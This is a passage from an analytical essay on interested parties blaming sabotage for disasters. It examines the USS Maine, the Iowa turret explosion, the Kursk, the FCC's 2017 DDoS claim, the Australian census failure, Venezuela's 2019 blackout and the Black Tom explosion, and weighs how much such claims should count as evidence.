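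The court met in private. Sigsbee had the right to attend and to question witnesses. He testified that the crew had followed all the safety rules, but he couldn't remember the coal being inspected and could only assume there was little of it in the forward bunkers. Divers, who could hardly see in the filthy water, found that the keel near the bow had bent into an upside-down V. The court asked one technical expert, Commander George Converse, whether an exploding magazine could have done this. Converse found that hard to imagine, but he couldn't say for certain that a mine would have set off the magazines. The court did not call Alger, or Charles Munroe, a chemist and authority on explosives who had offered his services.

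On 21 March the court concluded that a mine under the ship had set off the magazines. It said it could not identify who was responsible and, as President McKinley told Congress, found no fault in the officers or crew.

The Spanish ran their own investigation, and the Americans refused their offer of a joint one. Spain was no more neutral than the United States. The day after the explosion, a minister in Madrid cabled Havana to collect every fact that might prove Spain was not to blame. On 20 February the Spanish investigators concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship, mainly on the word of three officers who had circled the wreck in a small boat. Their later arguments were better. Witnesses had seen no column of water, there were no dead fish in the harbour, and nobody had found the wires needed to fire a mine under a motionless ship. The Spanish were probably right about the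 cause, despite their bias.

### Did the finding cause the war?

The United States declared war on Spain on 25 April, five weeks after the court reported. The two governments were already in dispute over Cuba before the explosion, and Congress had unanimously voted $50 million for defence while the court was still sitting. A finding of accident would not have settled that dispute. The finding of a mine did not show that Spain's government had laid it, and the American consul in Havana, Fitzhugh Lee, had been almost certain in February that it hadn't.

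Still, people in Washington were waiting for the result. A naval planning board that included Roosevelt wrote to Long on 16 March that an immediate report would make its work "very much simpler". On 20 March, before the court had signed its findings, McKinley's government told Madrid what they would be and demanded prompt action. Within about a week, it was insisting on Cuban independence. McKinley later argued that the loss of the ship showed Spain could not keep a visiting vessel safe, an argument that would have made no sense after an accident. Fahey thinks the loss of the *Maine* probably made war inevitable, especially once Sampson had blamed a mine. The finding seems to have hastened a war that was already likely and made it much harder for McKinley to avoid.

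### What the raised wreck showed

In 1911 army engineers built a dam around the wreck of the Maine and pumped out the water, so a new board of four naval officers and one army officer could see the damage that divers had only felt. The first court's main evidence for a mine was the bent keel, but the new board decided that exploding magazines could have bent it. About 45 feet further back, under the magazine for six-inch shells, the board found a section of bottom plating folded inwards and concluded that a mine had exploded there instead.

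Admiral Rickover, who had led the development of the Navy's nuclear submarines, reopened the question in the 1970s. Two specialists from naval laboratories, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, studied the 1911 photographs using what engineers had since learned about explosions and ships. They found none of the scarring that a mine touching or almost touching the hull should have left on the folded plate. They thought that water rushing into the sinking ship could have folded the plate, and that the keel bent as the front of the ship rolled over while still attached to the rest. Fahey adds that if a mine had first pushed the plate inwards, the magazine explosion a moment later would have flattened it against the hull.

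The case for a coal fire is weaker than the case against a mine. Nobody saw smoke, and the explosion destroyed most of whatever evidence there was. Rickover argued that such fires were common and hard to detect, and that the bunker beside the magazine had not been inspected for almost 12 hours, long enough for a fire to heat the shells.

Some researchers have since defended the mine theory. *What Really Sank the Maine?* (Allen, 1998) presented a study commissioned by National Geographic that reexamined whether coal or a mine was responsible, and Fahey counts Allen among the mine theory's supporters. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* mentions computer analysis suggesting that quite a small charge outside the hull could have set off the magazine. This answers the objection that a mine would have had to be very large, but it doesn't show that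 anyone laid one. No credible evidence of a plot has appeared in more than a century. An accident is much more likely, though not proven.

### The *Iowa*, 1989

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of a gun on the *Iowa* during an exercise near Puerto Rico. The explosion killed 47 sailors in the turret. In September the Navy announced that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, who had been in charge of the gun, had most probably caused it on purpose. The Navy was therefore blaming a disloyal insider rather than a foreign enemy, and Hartwig could not answer the charge because he was dead.

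The Navy's surface commander in the Atlantic had appointed the chief investigator, and the technical team came from naval establishments and other government bodies, including an army laboratory. The case against Hartwig had two parts, the first of which was psychological. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) prepared a personality profile, and naval investigators concluded from it that Hartwig was capable of the act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iowa Sailor Seen as Lonely, Troubled*, the FBI claimed in the profile that he had staged his death to look like an accident. That theory would fit equally well whether or not there were signs of suicide.

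The second part was physical evidence, foreign material that technicians had found on the shell that the explosion jammed in the barrel. At first they took it for the remains of an electronic timer. In October, after the Navy had publicly named Hartwig, they decided that there had been no electronic device. They attributed the residue instead to a chemical device made of steel wool, brake fluid and calcium hypochlorite, a bleaching agent, and the Navy continued to blame Hartwig.

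Hartwig's family and members of Congress objected. In March 1990 a House subcommittee concluded that the Navy had failed to prove its case, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast* (1990). The Navy replied that it had run more than 20,000 tests and ruled out possible accidental causes, the Roanoke Times reported.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had meanwhile asked Sandia National Laboratories to check the technical work. Sandia designs and tests components of nuclear weapons and did not answer to the Navy. GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), which contains Sandia's final report, explains how each piece of the supposed device could have got there innocently:

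- There was also steel wool on the shells from the turret's other two guns, which had not exploded. On the shell from the centre gun, there was some in grooves that had been sealed off from the blast.
- The chemicals attributed to brake fluid were also ingredients of a liquid that crews used to maintain the guns. Sailors had poured a large quantity of it into the barrel to free the jammed shell.
- Calcium and chlorine turned up elsewhere in the turret at similar levels. If there had been a chemical device, Sandia would have expected much more chlorine.

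Sandia also found a way for the powder to explode by accident. One hand lever controlled the hydraulic rammer, which pushed the shell into the gun at about 14 feet per second and then the powder bags at only one or two. On the day of the explosion, the rammer had pushed the powder much too far, up against the shell. Each bag contained stacked pellets of propellant, with a loose layer on top to adjust the weight and a pouch of black powder at the bottom. If the rammer drove the bags hard against the shell, pellets in the loose layer could break and throw burning fragments into the next bag's black powder. The danger was greater when the rammer moved faster or the loose layer had fewer pellets.

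Sandia tested this with hundreds of small-scale drop tests, many of which ended in explosions. The Navy then tried it at full scale at its own range in Virginia, and the bags ignited on 24 May 1990, the day before Sandia's experts were due to testify in the Senate. According to Sandia Lab News' *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name* (2026), the Navy immediately stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation.

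GAO's *Battleships* (1991) reported that Sandia could neither confirm nor rule out that the explosion was deliberate. But the Navy had argued for sabotage largely by eliminating other causes, and one of those causes turned out to be possible. In October 1991 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Frank Kelso, said there was no clear evidence against Hartwig and apologised to his family. He did not apologise to Kendall Truitt, a surviving shipmate whom some news reports had linked to the explosion. The National Interest's *Warship Mystery* quotes him explaining that the Navy had not accused Truitt of anything. The Navy has never officially determined the cause of the explosion.

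Hartwig's family lived for two years with the accusation that he had murdered 46 shipmates. Other crews were also in danger, because for eight months after the Navy blamed Hartwig, it had no finding that would have made it check how fast its sailors were ramming powder.

The Navy's own investigators had meanwhile found serious faults on the ship. Most of the men in the turret were not properly qualified for their jobs, and the gun was loaded with an improper combination of powder and shell. A later naval inspection confirmed that the crew had been testing experimental combinations without proper approval. The Navy said that none of this had caused the explosion. That is true of the immediate cause if Hartwig set off the explosion, but if the rammer did, an untrained man at its lever is close to the whole explanation.

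### The *Kursk*, 2000

The Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000, during a Northern Fleet exercise. All 118 men aboard died. Within days, senior naval officers said that a foreign submarine had probably collided with it. The United States and Britain denied that any of their submarines had been involved.

The claim had some basis, since Western submarines did follow Russian exercises, and American submarines had collided with Russian ones in northern waters in 1992 and 1993. But those boats had all got home. Norwegian seismologists had also recorded two explosions at the site, a little over two minutes apart, the second far larger than the first. One torpedo exploding and starting a fire that set off the others would explain this much more easily than a collision alone.

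A government commission under the deputy prime minister, Ilya Klebanov, kept the collision on its list of possible causes for more than a year, while prosecutors ran a separate criminal investigation. Salvage crews raised most of the wreck in October 2001. In July 2002, the prosecutor general, Vladimir Ustinov, announced that hydrogen peroxide, used as torpedo fuel, had leaked and exploded, and that the fire had set off the warheads in the bow. He ruled out a collision and charged nobody. Britain had stopped using this fuel after a torpedo exploded aboard the submarine *Sidon* in 1955.

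President Vladimir Putin had removed the fleet's commander, Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, and several other officers in December 2001, officially over how they had organised the exercise. Popov never accepted the official cause of the sinking. In 2021 he told a Russian news agency that a NATO submarine had hit the *Kursk* and that he was 90% sure which one, though he would not name it without proof. Other retired officers have made similar claims. The salvagers cut off the wrecked bow before lifting the rest of the submarine, which allowed doubters to imagine that the bow held the missing evidence.

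A commander in Popov's position still has a reputation to protect after he retires. If the torpedo was to blame, his fleet sent men to sea with a weapon it could not handle safely, whereas if a NATO submarine was to blame, he lost a ship to an enemy. His claim is also hard to disprove because the navies that could say where their submarines were are the ones he accuses.

The harm done by the collision claim is harder to determine. It added to the distrust of families who had already heard officials give false accounts of the rescue. At least 23 men survived the explosions for some hours in the stern, and Russia took four days to accept foreign help. The delay probably had more to do with secrecy and pride than with any theory of the cause, and investigators believed the men had died before foreign divers could have reached them.

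### What the motive explains

In each case, blaming a saboteur or a foreign navy suited the people in charge. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990) on the *Iowa* argued that the theory about Hartwig came from the FBI's profile, but that the Navy "obviously wanted to believe it" because the theory ruled out deadly flaws in its old battleships.

These investigators may have wanted to believe their explanations, but there is little evidence that they were lying. Sigsbee's first order on reaching the deck was to post sentries against boarders, so he seems to have believed that he was under attack before he had time to consider his career. In 1990 the Navy ran a test that discredited its own theory, and it announced the test the same day. Sandia would presumably have heard the result anyway, but a navy determined to protect a known falsehood would probably never have run the test.

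Roosevelt's sincerity is harder to judge. RealClearHistory's *TR Got Fame He Wanted After USS Maine Explosion* (2021) argues that he knew enough about ships to suspect a bunker fire and promoted sabotage as a pretext for war. But according to Rickover, Roosevelt could not shake off the thought of "dirty treachery", although he also thought that the truth might never come out. It seems more likely that he had talked himself into believing the sabotage claim.

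The motive also fails to explain why navies so often admit to accidents. GAO lists six earlier fatal explosions in American battleship turrets. Two on the *Mississippi*, in 1924 and 1943, killed 47 and 43 men. The Navy had the same motive to blame a saboteur then, and in 1943 the country was at war, but it blamed burning debris or gas left in the barrels by earlier shots. The French traced the loss of their battleship *Jena* in 1907 to an accidental magazine explosion, after an inquiry that Rickover considered particularly thorough. He noted that the French investigated in their own port and at a calm time.

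So a wish to avoid blame doesn't seem to be enough to make a navy claim sabotage. The *Mississippi* fires had a familiar explanation. The *Iowa* explosion did not, because the gun had not fired that day. At Havana, a coal fire was the familiar explanation, but a hostile power was within sight of the ship. Navies seem to blame an enemy when they lack an ordinary explanation or already have an enemy in mind.

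### What the method explains

The two American investigations had faults that would have made them unreliable even if nobody had stood to gain. One fault was secrecy. The 1898 court met in private and published its witnesses' testimony and its conclusions, but not the reasoning connecting them, so readers could only guess why it had rejected a coal fire. The secrecy did not prevent leaks. Lee was cabling Washington about a mine in February, three weeks before the court finished.

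The choice of experts mattered as much. Converse had spent years working with torpedoes and underwater explosions, so he could recognise the effects of a mine and was perhaps inclined to see them. Alger would have argued the opposite case. In the *Iowa* investigation, many of the technicians came from the establishments that looked after the Navy's guns and powder. An FBI laboratory also examined the metal band from the jammed shell and found no evidence of an electronic device, but the Navy still blamed Hartwig. The experts in both cases were competent, but neither investigation had someone whose job was to disagree with the investigators.

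Committing early to one explanation did the most damage. Five days after the 1898 court first met, Sampson was already speculating about the size and position of a mine in front of the young officer who directed the divers. That officer's reports then became the main evidence about the wreck. GAO records that the technical team in the *Iowa* investigation began with seven kinds of accident and added a deliberate act only later. The National Interest's *In 1989, an Explosion on the Battleship USS Iowa Killed 47 Sailors* therefore goes too far in making the more serious accusation that the investigators started with their conclusion and fitted evidence to it. But once the Navy had settled on Hartwig, it continued to blame him even after replacing the timer in its theory with a chemical device, just as the 1911 board continued to blame a mine after moving its supposed location 45 feet. When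 the evidence for a conclusion collapses and investigators promptly find new evidence for the same conclusion, it is reasonable to suspect that they chose the conclusion before they had the evidence.

Defenders of military investigators can fairly reply that nobody else could have done the work. In 1898 few civilians knew what a mine did to a steel hull. Only the Navy still fired guns like the *Iowa*'s, and Sandia acknowledged drawing heavily on the Navy's extensive investigation. Armed forces also have real enemies who want to sink their ships, so an inquiry that ruled out attack from the start would be just as biased as one that assumed it. Some secrecy is legitimate too, since a submarine's wreck contains things that no navy would show a rival. Naval officers can also be independent. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* says that the 1898 court seems to have done its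 best to reach an unbiased verdict.

These cases are a good argument for including military experts in an inquiry, but a weaker one for letting them have the last word. Their expertise helped most with collecting facts, such as how far the rammer had travelled or where the keel had bent. The mistakes came in interpreting those facts, and outsiders could help with that if they had access. The Spanish officers in their small boat lacked such access and learned very little. Sandia's team toured the turrets, took samples and interviewed the crew. Anyone investigating an AI developer's incident would similarly need to see the logs. Being outside the Navy was not enough, though. The Pentagon's inspector general was outside it and still decided that the Navy's criminal investigators had treated Hartwig and Truitt properly.

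The strongest case against the claim that a mine sank the Maine in Havana harbour came from inside the Navy. Rickover was an admiral, Hansen and Price worked in naval laboratories, and the Navy published the book. But they wrote 78 years after the explosion, when Captain Sigsbee and every member of the court of inquiry were dead and no shipbuilding budget depended on the answer.

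## Cyberattack as the explanation for a failed computer system

When a website fails for one night, most of the evidence is in the logs, where a server records when each request arrived, where it came from and what was requested. The same machines are often working again by the next morning, and there is no wreck to examine, as there was when army engineers pumped out the water and inspected the keel of the *Maine* thirteen years after it sank. The owner of the system, or a contractor the owner pays, holds the logs and decides who may see them. The logs may soon be lost if nobody saves them.

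Outsiders can't learn much from watching the failure either. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a computer service with so much traffic that ordinary users can't reach it. In a distributed attack, or DDoS, the traffic comes from many machines at once. A service that suddenly becomes popular can fail in much the same way, and both can happen together. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, for example, reported attacks in January 2025, just as large numbers of new users were arriving. Someone whose web page won't load can't see the traffic, so they can't tell whether it comes from attackers, ordinary users or both.

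The owner of a failed website can blame a cyberattack without naming a culprit, because nobody expects the owner to know who controls a few thousand machines in other countries. Union Carbide had to explain how a particular worker got to a particular tank, and his colleagues could dispute its account. Such attacks are also common, so the claim is rarely absurd. An honest victim may struggle to prove that an attack happened, because the best evidence is in logs that it may not want to publish. The logs could contain users' addresses or reveal weak defences to the next attacker.

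### The FCC's comment system, May 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the United States. In spring 2017 its chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The public could comment through the agency's website.

At about 11 p.m. on Sunday 7 May, the comedian John Oliver criticised the plan on his television programme and urged viewers to object. He gave them a web address that led straight to the FCC's comment site. Traffic jumped at around 11.30, and the comment system became unavailable early on Monday. That afternoon David Bray, the agency's chief information officer, announced that its analysis had revealed multiple DDoS attacks. He called them "deliberate attempts by external actors" and said that the attackers had not been trying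 to file comments themselves.

The FCC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, investigated for a year and reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service (DDoS) Attacks* (2018) attributed the failure to a surge of real visitors combined with poor system design. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2020), a contractor measured a 3,116% increase in traffic between 7 and 8 May, to about 32 times the earlier level.

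Comments also rose sharply. TV Technology's *FCC Comment Filing System Flooded* (2017) reports an average of 5,771 a day in the previous week. GAO gives a peak of about 249,000 on 8 May, roughly 43 times as many. The comparison with traffic is rough, because the figures cover different periods and both people and software can file comments. Still, much of the traffic evidently came from somebody who wanted to file a comment, which is hard to reconcile with Bray's description.

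The timing also suggested that the traffic came from Oliver's audience. Investigators found that it spiked exactly when the programme gave out the information, when the episode appeared on YouTube and when Oliver tweeted the link. In an email on 8 May, quoted by Federal Times, Bray had said he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server, and suggested that Oliver's video had "triggered the trolls". The timing alone doesn't rule this out, because trolls watching the programme would have arrived at the same moments as everyone else.

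The investigators therefore needed a way to tell trolls from fans, so they looked for signs of coordination. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the report as saying that a DDoS attack may involve identical requests, identical user-agents (the labels browsers use to identify themselves) or large waves of simultaneous activity. The investigators found none of these, and the FBI told them it had no intelligence of a coordinated attack. They did find some odd traffic and couldn't rule out that individuals had tried to disrupt the site. But this traffic was minuscule compared with the rest, and they didn't believe it had measurably slowed anything.

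The system was weak enough for an audience alone to overwhelm it. When the FCC tested it in June 2017, after adding hardware, it became unstable at 500 simultaneous simulated users. By December it could handle more than 3,000. On 12 July it accepted at least 1.4 million comments without a reported disruption. The FCC didn't introduce its limits on suspected attack traffic until late August, so more capacity and tidier software had apparently been enough to keep the system running.

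The agency had also missed a chance to prepare. A representative of Oliver's programme had emailed the press office about the coming segment, but the press office decided not to reply and nobody told the computer staff. According to Cavanagh (2018), in *Cyberattacks During FCC’s ‘Net Neutrality’ Fight?*, the inspector general thought a warning might have let the staff prevent or reduce the trouble. They would have known what to expect, because the same system had failed in 2014 after an earlier Oliver segment.

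### Who at the FCC believed it

Bray probably believed that the system had been attacked. In an internal email on 8 May, he argued that normal people can't file comments over and over in less than a millisecond. His staff had found many automated requests that didn't result in comments, and had traced them to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. An attack could produce this pattern, but a badly designed system under strain could also produce many requests without comments. GAO mentions that in June the FCC removed redundant internal processes for handling web requests.

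But Bray had announced the result of an "analysis", and the investigators found that nobody had done one. Leo Wong, the agency's head of information security, told them that "preliminary assessment" would be a better term. Tony Summerlin, a contractor who advised the computer staff, called it an "observation" and said he had argued with Bray at length about the word. Bray may have been honestly mistaken about the attack, but he still overstated how carefully anyone had checked. The second error mattered more to outsiders because they couldn't see the logs and had to rely on his claim that somebody had studied them.

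Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018) reports that the agency's own expert on the comment system and Matthew Berry, Pai's chief of staff, disagreed with Bray's conclusion. Pai later told senators that he too had doubts early on, but that Bray's confidence and the silence of the other computer staff had persuaded him. Yet Summerlin, who had quarrelled with Bray in private, was one of the two people who Pai said had confirmed the story to him in a meeting. Pai blamed a culture in which staff hesitated to contradict Bray in front of management.

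The agency's behaviour also didn't match its announcement. It never classified the event internally as a security incident, never reported it to the government's computer emergency team and prepared none of the documents its own procedures required after an attack. This may mean that nobody at the agency believed in the attack, but it may also have been carelessness, since GAO later found that the FCC had been slow to report several other incidents.

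The story became more detailed when Congress asked about it. In June 2017, Pai sent two senators answers that he said Bray had prepared, which described a "non-traditional DDoS attack" by automated bots. To explain why the FCC hadn't alerted the Department of Homeland Security, the answers also claimed that the FBI had agreed that this was not a "significant cyber incident". According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*, two FBI employees told investigators that the bureau had not agreed to this and doesn't classify attacks that way. Gizmodo also recounts that when journalists reported that the agency had no written analysis of the attack, a spokesman replied that its cloud contractors held logs documenting it. The investigators found that logs were "not readily available".

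In late July, the FCC's computer staff looked for signs of malicious intent but concluded that they lacked the information and tools to determine whether there was any. The comment system didn't store a visitor's internet address with each comment, so staff would have had to match addresses to comments by comparing times in a separate log. The FCC could not have proved a real attack with these records either. A system's owner controls the evidence partly by deciding what to record, often years earlier and for unrelated reasons.

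Political opponents thought the motive was obvious. Senator Ron Wyden called the story convenient cover for ignoring millions of people who supported net neutrality. A flood of objections was certainly more awkward for Pai than an attack by trolls. But Bray made the claim first, and by Pai's account the previous administration had hired him, so he had no obvious reason to protect Pai's policy. He was, however, responsible for the system that had crashed. Admitting an overload also can't have seemed disastrous, since the FCC had publicly blamed the 2014 failure on the public's response. (FCC officials later told reporters that an attack had caused that one too, which its security staff denied, according to Gizmodo.)

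Investigators referred the false statements to federal prosecutors, who declined in June 2018 to charge anyone. The day before the report came out, Pai issued a statement blaming Bray, who had left the agency the previous August. The FCC had moved from blaming outsiders to blaming a former subordinate. Pai told the Senate that he had wanted to correct the record but had kept quiet because the inspector general had asked for confidentiality, according to Nextgov's *FCC Chief* (2018). Senator Brian Schatz doubted that silence had been Pai's only option. Bray's side said the investigators had never contacted him. This is a gap in the inquiry, because he might have explained what he saw in the traffic, but it doesn't affect the finding that nobody had done the analysis he cited.

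### The Australian census, August 2016

The FCC's critics could say that there had been no attack. Australia's census failure nine months earlier is harder to judge, because there were attacks but the site should have withstood them.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics asked people to complete their census forms online on the night of 9 August 2016, but it closed the site that evening and left only a message that the system was very busy. The next morning the chief statistician, David Kalisch, announced that four DDoS attacks had brought the site down. CircleID's *Australia's First Online Census Halted Due to Multiple DDoS Attacks* (2016) reports that the bureau described the attacks as malicious, launched from offshore and meant to sabotage the census.

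The government started to retreat within hours. The minister responsible, Michael McCormack, said that nobody had "attacked" the site as such, and the prime minister's cybersecurity adviser, Alastair MacGibbon, said that technical problems had made the effects worse. The Conversation considered McCormack's point a quibble, but accurate in that this kind of attack doesn't get into a system or take data. That distinction mattered to people who had just sent the government details of their households.

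Several failures led from the attacks to the site's closure. The organisers had planned to block foreign traffic if necessary (geoblocking), but the block failed. According to Lifehacker Australia, a Senate hearing was told that Nextgen, which provided the internet connection, may have set it up incorrectly. IBM, which ran the online census, admitted that it should have properly tested whether its router could recover from a failure. Lifehacker Australia explains that the router became overloaded, which caused a false alarm in the monitoring system. The bureau then shut the site itself as a precaution, to protect the answers it had already collected.

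So the bureau itself took the census offline, because of a false alarm that the attackers probably didn't know they had caused. The attacks did trigger the shutdown, but saying that they brought down the site leaves out the foreign traffic that should never have got through, the untested router and the misread monitor. Any of these would have been a reason to blame the organisers.

The bureau partly admitted this in its defence, saying, "Had these events occurred in isolation, the online system would have been maintained." The events were probably connected, though the statement makes them sound like a run of bad luck. A working geoblock would have reduced the traffic reaching the router, and a router that kept working wouldn't have set off the alarm. The bureau had paid about 470,000 Australian dollars for a load test, which checks whether a site can serve a large number of ordinary users.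 Such a test reveals little about what happens when the defences against hostile users fail.

The government commissioned an insider, MacGibbon, to review the failure. He had spoken for the government on the first day, and his team came mostly from government departments and included a liaison officer from the bureau. A Senate committee held its own inquiry. According to IAPP's summary of a press account, both reports criticised the bureau, IBM and the government's oversight. They found that preparation for a cyberattack was poor, incident plans were clearly inadequate, and the rules for when to alert a superior were unclear.

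MacGibbon put most of the blame on IBM, because the attacks were relatively small and should not have brought the site down. But he also criticised the bureau for trusting IBM too much. Lifehacker Australia's *#CensusFail 2016* quotes him as saying that if IBM wrote in an email that the protection worked, "the ABS took comfort". IBM eventually paid 30 million dollars in compensation.

Describing the attacks as large excused everyone involved, including the bureau, but describing them as small helped the government claim money from its contractor. IBM and Nextgen blamed each other. Hiring contractors, one of Hood's agency strategies, shifted part of the blame here, but it also meant that the bureau no longer had sole control of the evidence. Each company had technical records and a reason to show that the other was at fault.

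### Venezuela's blackout, March 2019

On 7 March 2019 most of Venezuela lost electricity. According to MR Online, which is sympathetic to the government, power returned to Caracas and other central and eastern areas within 72 hours, but not to the western states of Mérida and Zulia until 12 March. President Nicolás Maduro already faced a collapsing economy and a challenge from the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who had claimed the presidency in January with American support.

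Within hours, the government accused the United States of a cyberattack. Maduro said American hackers had first shut down the Guri dam, which supplies about 80% of the country's electricity, and then struck several "electromagnetic" blows, the Associated Press (2019) reported. According to Green Left's *Venezuela’s power grid disabled by cyber attack*, also a sympathetic account, communications minister Jorge Rodríguez named the control system that the attackers had supposedly entered and said they had targeted three of the dam's five generators. Rodríguez promised to present evidence to the United Nations and other international bodies.

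Venezuelan engineers instead blamed wildfires. Power from the Guri dam travels west along a few very long 765,000-volt lines. According to the engineers' account, summarised in Elcano Royal Institute's *Blackouts in Venezuela*, the fires overheated one of the main lines, and the others failed when they had to carry its load. Caracas Chronicles' *Nationwide Blackout in Venezuela* (2019) compares the lines to a bicycle chain. When they failed, the turbines had nothing to drive, and their protection systems switched them off.

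The turbines would therefore have stopped under either explanation, so the fact that they stopped doesn't favor one over the other. Control room records could show whether the lines or the turbines failed first, and an inspection could show whether the ground under the lines had burned. The government controlled access to the control room, and the state owned the lines and the dam.

The engineers had to argue from less direct evidence. They said that the dam's computers were on a closed network, not connected to the internet. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was also offline. PROFMEX's *Maduro Says Multiple Cyberattacks Backed by US to Blame* reports that Lara, one of the people Reuters interviewed, inferred from the slow recovery that the fault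 lay in the lines leaving Guri rather than in the plant. The Associated Press noted that the engineers it consulted were speculating about the fire.

The best evidence that a fire started the blackout is the condition of the power lines. Operators have to cut back the vegetation under a line because a fire there can disable it. Two engineers said that routine clearing had stopped three years earlier, and Caracas Chronicles, whose writers oppose the government, added that anyone driving through the countryside could see the overgrown corridors. The lack of clearing means the grid had become easy to break, whether by fire or by an enemy, but it doesn't prove that a fire started the blackout.

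Supporters of the government replied, according to MR Online, that the failures fit a pattern of sabotage. The same line had developed faults in 2013, one of them shortly before mayoral elections, and the opposition had blamed a vegetation fire then too. But a line that nobody maintains will also fail repeatedly, for similar reasons each time. When the power failed again later in March 2019, the authorities again announced a cyberattack. Caracas got its electricity back within hours but lost it again that night, allegedly to another attack, amid reports of a fire in three transformers beside the dam.

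Rodríguez promised to show evidence to the United Nations, but gave the public only an accusation, with details that only the government could confirm. The claim wasn't absurd, since the United States had a motive and capable hackers. But people could see from the road that the lines had been neglected.

### How long each story lasted

All three bodies blamed an attack within a day, before anyone could have studied the logs properly. None identified a person a court could question. Each had also neglected something that was cheap to fix compared with the cost of the failure, such as the capacity of a comment form, a router test or the bushes under a power line.

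The census story changed fastest. The minister qualified it within a day, and the official reviews later that year still included the attacks but concluded that the organisers should have been ready for them. The FCC's story lasted 15 months, from May 2017 to August 2018. It was still in place when the commission made the decision it concerned, voting in December 2017 to repeal the net neutrality rules. The vote followed party lines and would probably have gone the same way without the story. In Venezuela, the government was still repeating its claim weeks later and extending it to new failures.

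The three cases differed in who besides the system's owner could get at the records. The evidence was not obviously stronger in the cases that ended sooner, and the Australian bureau's claim was the easiest to defend because the bureau had suffered real attacks. In Australia, two contractors were blaming each other in front of a Senate committee. The FCC had an inspector general who could read its emails, interview its staff and question the contractor that had watched the traffic arrive. Venezuela's government faced no comparable inquiry with access to its control rooms. In the model given earlier, the chance of exposure was a single number, p. For a failed computer system, that chance depends heavily on whether anyone outside the owner's control has a copy of the logs.

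## How much an interested party's claim of sabotage should count

Most people who hear a claim of sabotage will never see the logs or the wreck. They have only the word of an organization that gains if they believe it. The claim is still evidence of sabotage if the organization would be more likely to make it after a real attack than after an accident. A motive to claim sabotage shrinks that difference, because the organization will also claim it after some accidents. This makes the claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the motive doesn't make real attacks any rarer.

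An interested party's claim of sabotage would count against sabotage only if the party were more likely to make it after an accident than after an attack. This could happen if a government hid real attacks to avoid looking weak and invented others to explain its breakdowns. But the pattern is odd enough that nobody should assume it without evidence.

### Attacks that people took for accidents

In July 1916 the United States was still neutral in the First World War, but its factories were selling munitions to Britain, France and Russia. Many shipments left from Black Tom, a pier in New York Harbor that belonged to the Lehigh Valley Railroad. Shortly after midnight on 30 July, guards saw fires there. At 2:08 a.m. the munitions exploded, breaking windows in Manhattan and waking people as far away as Maryland. At least four people died.

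Officials decided within a day that the Black Tom explosion was an accident. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1916 Black Tom Explosion in Jersey City*, the police arrested senior officials of the railroad and of the company that operated the depot, and President Woodrow Wilson called the explosion "a regrettable incident at a private railroad terminal". The depot had already had three smaller explosions, and it had no fence and fewer than ten guards. To save $25, the owner of a barge carrying 100,000 pounds of TNT had tied it to the pier instead of mooring it offshore as the rules required.

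The authorities also had reasons to suspect Germany, which wanted to stop the shipments. They had already caught one German trying to blow up a railway bridge in Maine and another building bombs to put on ships. But several agencies shared the investigation, and none had much experience of foreign plots. Wilson was also running for re-election as the man who had kept the country out of the war, so he had a political reason to prefer an accident to a German attack.

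The railroad argued in court that the fire had started by spontaneous combustion, though it might seem to have had the most to gain from blaming a saboteur. Ward (1921), in the appeal court opinion *Lehigh Valley R. v. Allied Machinery Co. of America*, explains that the trial judge had told the jury it didn't matter whom the railroad let into the yard if the fire started by itself, but that the lack of security mattered a great deal if somebody lit it, because people already feared attacks by German sympathisers. Yet the railroad had admitted in sworn answers to two other lawsuits that the fire was arson. It also had a suspect, Michael Kristoff. Pika, Konrad and Ingenlath (2025), in *The Black Tom Explosion*, recount that the railroad's detectives followed him from November 1916 to April 1917, and that it kept their reports confidential.

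In *Lehigh Valley R. Co. v. State of Russia*, Manton (1927) treated a fire in the railroad's yard as deliberate and still held the railroad liable for Russia's lost munitions, at about $984,000. In breach of federal rules, the railroad had kept no locomotive in the yard to pull burning cars clear, so engines had to come from two and a half miles away while the fire spread. The missing locomotive was therefore an enabling condition of the loss, even though an arsonist triggered it.

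In January 1924 the railroad asked the Mixed Claims Commission, which the United States and Germany had set up to settle war claims, to make Germany pay for the explosion. The railroad now stood to gain millions of dollars by blaming a German saboteur, so its claim of sabotage deserved more suspicion than before.

The commission dismissed the case in 1930. *Proskauer Lecture 2023* (Ives, 2023) reports that the commission accepted that German agents had boasted of blowing up Black Tom but thought the boasts were probably false. The commission also complained that someone seemed to have chosen which detectives' reports it received, and it called two confessed German agents, Paul Hilken and Fred Herrmann, proven liars.

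On Christmas Day 1930, Hilken searched his house in Baltimore and found an old magazine with a message Herrmann had written in lemon juice (Nelson 2012, *The Explosion and the Testimony*). It mentioned the "Jersey City Terminal" and Kristoff. The commission's umpire, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, agreed that the message would prove Germany's guilt if it was genuine. But it came from a man the commission had just branded a liar, and it matched the disputed points of the American case suspiciously well. Roberts rejected it in 1932, then reopened the case a year later to examine evidence that German witnesses had deceived the commission. In June 1939, he and the American commissioner ruled that the message was authentic, that Germany had knowingly submitted false pleadings and that it was responsible for the explosion. The railroad and the other claimants won about $50 million.

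The German commissioner had withdrawn that March and accused Roberts of bias, so two Americans made the final decision. The New York Public Library's *New York on the Front Line* (2015) calls the evidence less than conclusive. German sabotage is still the most likely explanation. If so, the officials of 1916 reached the wrong conclusion within a day, and it took 23 years to correct it.

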